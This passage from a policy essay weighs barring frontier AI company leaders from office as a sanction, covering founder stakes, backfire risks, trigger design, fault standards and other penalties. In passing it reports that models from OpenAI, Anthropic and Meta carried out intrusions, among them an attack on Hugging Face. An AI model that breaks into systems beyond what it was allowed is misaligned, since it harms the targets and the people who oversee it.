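Anthropic's 2026 filing makes it possible to estimate what money and office are worth to the founder of a frontier AI company. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a block of 846.8 million other shares is about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, that stake would be worth about $21 billion.

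A $2 billion corporate fine would cost such a founder about $28 million, or roughly 0.13% of the stake. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, after which the same fine would cost each of them less than $6 million.

Once a founder has given away most of their shares as pledged, they also have less to gain financially from cutting corners, but almost as much to lose from a bar as before. If releasing a model early raised the company's value by 0.1%, a founder would gain about $21 million before the donation and about $4 million after it. If the founder would pay $200 million to avoid a bar, the threat of one would deter the early release if the probability of being barred exceeded about 11% before the donation, or about 2% after it.

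This calculation leaves out the motives that probably matter most. A founder who gives away billions has shown that money is not their main motive, and may value beating a less careful rival far more than $4 million. Losing office and losing to that rival would both hurt such a founder badly. Which would hurt more varies from founder to founder, and no study has measured it.

The founders' voting power weakens the threat of a bar. The special share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the vote has no economic value, so they would keep this control even if they gave away their wealth. A barred founder could stay in that company, but could not decide alone how to cast the vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. A barred founder would also lose control over daily decisions about which models to train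 and when to release them. A bar would take away much less from a founder who alone controlled most of the votes at a company.

A barred leader's successor would face the same competition. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow down alone. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* cites Friedman (2025), in which Elon Musk explains that he held back on AI until he decided that it was "happening whether I do it or not". A new chief executive could easily reason the same way. But the successor would also face the threat of a bar, and so might act differently even with the same views about AI.

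These conditions suggest using the threat of a bar narrowly. A chief executive deciding whether to sign a false statement about a particular test would have good reason to fear a bar, because the statement would be precise and signed. The threat would be much weaker for a chief executive deciding how much to spend on monitoring.

### How a bar could backfire

A bar might lead companies to promise less. Anthropic's response to SB 53, whose maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, shows how this could happen. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Lawyers protecting a chief executive's career would presumably be even more cautious.

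The remedy is to stop companies from writing all of their own rules. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board of experts sets the standards under the SEC's supervision. A similar body for AI could decide which tests every frontier developer must run, and leaders who lie about those tests could be barred from office. Gallagher also cites Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That pace is a reason to start with a few basic tests, but it does not excuse false statements about them.

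Staff might also hide incidents, or persuade themselves that a model was safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a bar would put the chief executive's career at risk, on top of the commercial pressure, and the people judging the model would often work for that chief executive.

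The law could encourage honest reporting by promising that no leader would be barred over an incident that the company reported promptly and in full, and by reserving the bar for concealment. Some careless leaders would escape, but this would be worthwhile if authorities received reports they could not get otherwise. Slabe notes that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI after the attack and did not sue. Regulators therefore cannot count on victims to expose what happened.

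A harder objection is that leaders and researchers might move abroad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to add rules to SB 53, so regulation does not always drive companies away. But those rules would bind companies, and an executive may feel differently about a law that threatens their own career. A government can reduce the incentive to leave by applying the bar to any company that sells frontier models in its market, wherever its leaders live. A government with a large market could do this more easily, but even it would have little hold over a company that served only foreign customers.

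Governments could also use bars against political enemies, and a vague standard such as "unfitness" would make this easy. Florida's complaint against Altman quotes a New Yorker article in which an unnamed board member called him "unconstrained by truth". Such opinions would become central evidence if a court had to judge a leader's character, but they would matter less if it had to decide whether the leader had signed a false test report.

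Defining the offence narrowly would not stop an official from choosing whom to pursue. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed intrusions by their models, so a government that barred only OpenAI's leader over such an incident would have to explain why. An independent court should decide whether to bar a leader, and the authority that brings cases should publish its reasons when it declines to bring a comparable one. Even with these safeguards, the threat of an investigation could make a chief executive more agreeable to the government.

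Finally, a bar might remove a careful leader and leave AI development to reckless ones. Friedman raises a similar worry about letting a company fail when it is close to a safety breakthrough, because its talent and assets could go to less scrupulous owners. A court could respond by letting a barred leader continue safety research without any power over releases. But almost every founder of a frontier AI company could claim to be more careful than the competition, and a leader who had lied about a safety test would have a weak claim.

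### Designing a bar for AI

The effect of a bar depends most on what conduct triggers it. False reporting is the easiest trigger to prove and the hardest to abuse, but a bar limited to it would not apply to a leader who openly releases an untested model. A bar for defying an order would apply to that leader if an authority noticed in time and had the power to give orders. A bar for reckless breach needs no order and would cover the most conduct, but courts would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, on questions that divide experts. A sensible law might start with false reporting and defiance, and add recklessness once there are agreed standards for judging it.

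The standard of fault involves a similar choice. Requiring proof of actual knowledge rewards leaders for not asking questions, while a "should have known" standard puts honest leaders at more risk when a decision turns out badly. A bar that required no proof of fault would be the simplest to impose, but it would probably have to be short, as in the American health cases.

Naming a responsible executive in advance would make either standard easier to apply. British banks already do this for their senior managers. An AI company could be required to name the person with the final say over each release, who would sign a statement that the promised tests were complete. However, the company might name someone without real power. Anthropic's original policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, and a law that attached the bar to such a post might only result in someone being paid well to take the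 blame. Requiring the chief executive to sign as well would reduce that risk, but some signatures would become a formality.

An AI bar should cover private companies, which the SEC's bar does not. It could forbid a person from directing the training or release of frontier models anywhere, while leaving them free to run an ordinary software business. A bar on all AI work would be harder to evade, but it would also keep good researchers away from safety problems that few other people can solve.

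AI changes so quickly that a bar of two to five years would probably be long enough to deter leaders. A longer bar would be easier to justify as a way to prevent further harm than as a deterrent, for instance if a leader had hidden test results more than once.

An authority may need to act before it can finish a case. Suspending the leader at once protects the public if the leader is the danger, but a wrongly suspended leader may lose the job to a replacement. The authority could instead suspend only the leader's power to approve releases, and a judge could review the suspension within about two weeks, as the nuclear regulator's judges do. The full bar would wait for a proper hearing. Letting every appeal delay the bar would be fairer to the leader, but a rich leader could stay in office for several more years by paying for appeals.

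A bar that ignored shares would leave some founders with much of their power. Forcing a founder to sell a $21 billion stake would be far harsher than most fines. Removing the founder's votes but letting them keep the stake's value would be more proportionate. At Anthropic, the law could require a barred founder to leave the company that holds the special share. One departure would change little, but a fifth departure could end the founders' control of the company. A court should know this before it signs the order.

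A barred founder's advice is harder to regulate than their votes. A ban on paid advisory roles would be easy to enforce, but a successor could still call the founder for advice. A ban on all contact would prevent this in theory, but it would also stop the founder from warning the successor about a flaw that nobody else understood.

### Combining a bar with other sanctions

| Sanction | Main advantage over a bar | Main gap | How a bar could help |
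|---|---|---|---|
| Fine based on turnover | Needs proof only against the company | Leaves the leader in post | Puts the leader's own job at risk |
| Recovery of pay | Takes back some of the gain | Misses the rise in the value of a founder's shares | Adds a loss that does not depend on pay |
| Criminal liability | Carries the strongest public condemnation | Convictions are rare and slow | Keeps a convicted leader out of the industry |
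| Order stopping a release | Prevents harm immediately | Leaves the same person in charge | Gives the leader a personal reason to obey |

Where shareholders can control the chief executive, turnover-based fines are the best substitute for a bar. They are less effective at a company like Anthropic, where public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. A company could still reduce its fine by handing over evidence against its leader, provided that someone other than the leader, such as the board's independent directors, controlled what it handed over.

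Recovering pay suits a manager who received a bonus for launching on time. Founders usually profit through their shares, so a recovery order would need to cover gains from share sales after the breach. Working out how much of a gain came from one early release would be difficult because AI share prices move for many reasons.

Slabe proposes a corporate offence that would largely avoid the problem of proving what someone knew. Prosecutors would have to show that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only internally, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. If the harm was great enough, the offence would cover accidents such as the Hugging Face attack, for which a bar is badly suited. A trial could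 also reveal who had ignored warnings, and an authority could then seek to bar that person in a separate case with its own standard of proof.

An order stopping the release would be the most effective measure in the case of the finished model with three weeks of tests missing. It would take effect before any harm and remove most of the gain from cheating, because the company could not launch early. But the authority would have to know that tests were missing, and for that it would depend on the chief executive's signed statement that testing was complete. A bar for signing a false statement would discourage the chief executive from lying about the tests, and a bar for defying the order would make it risky to launch anyway.
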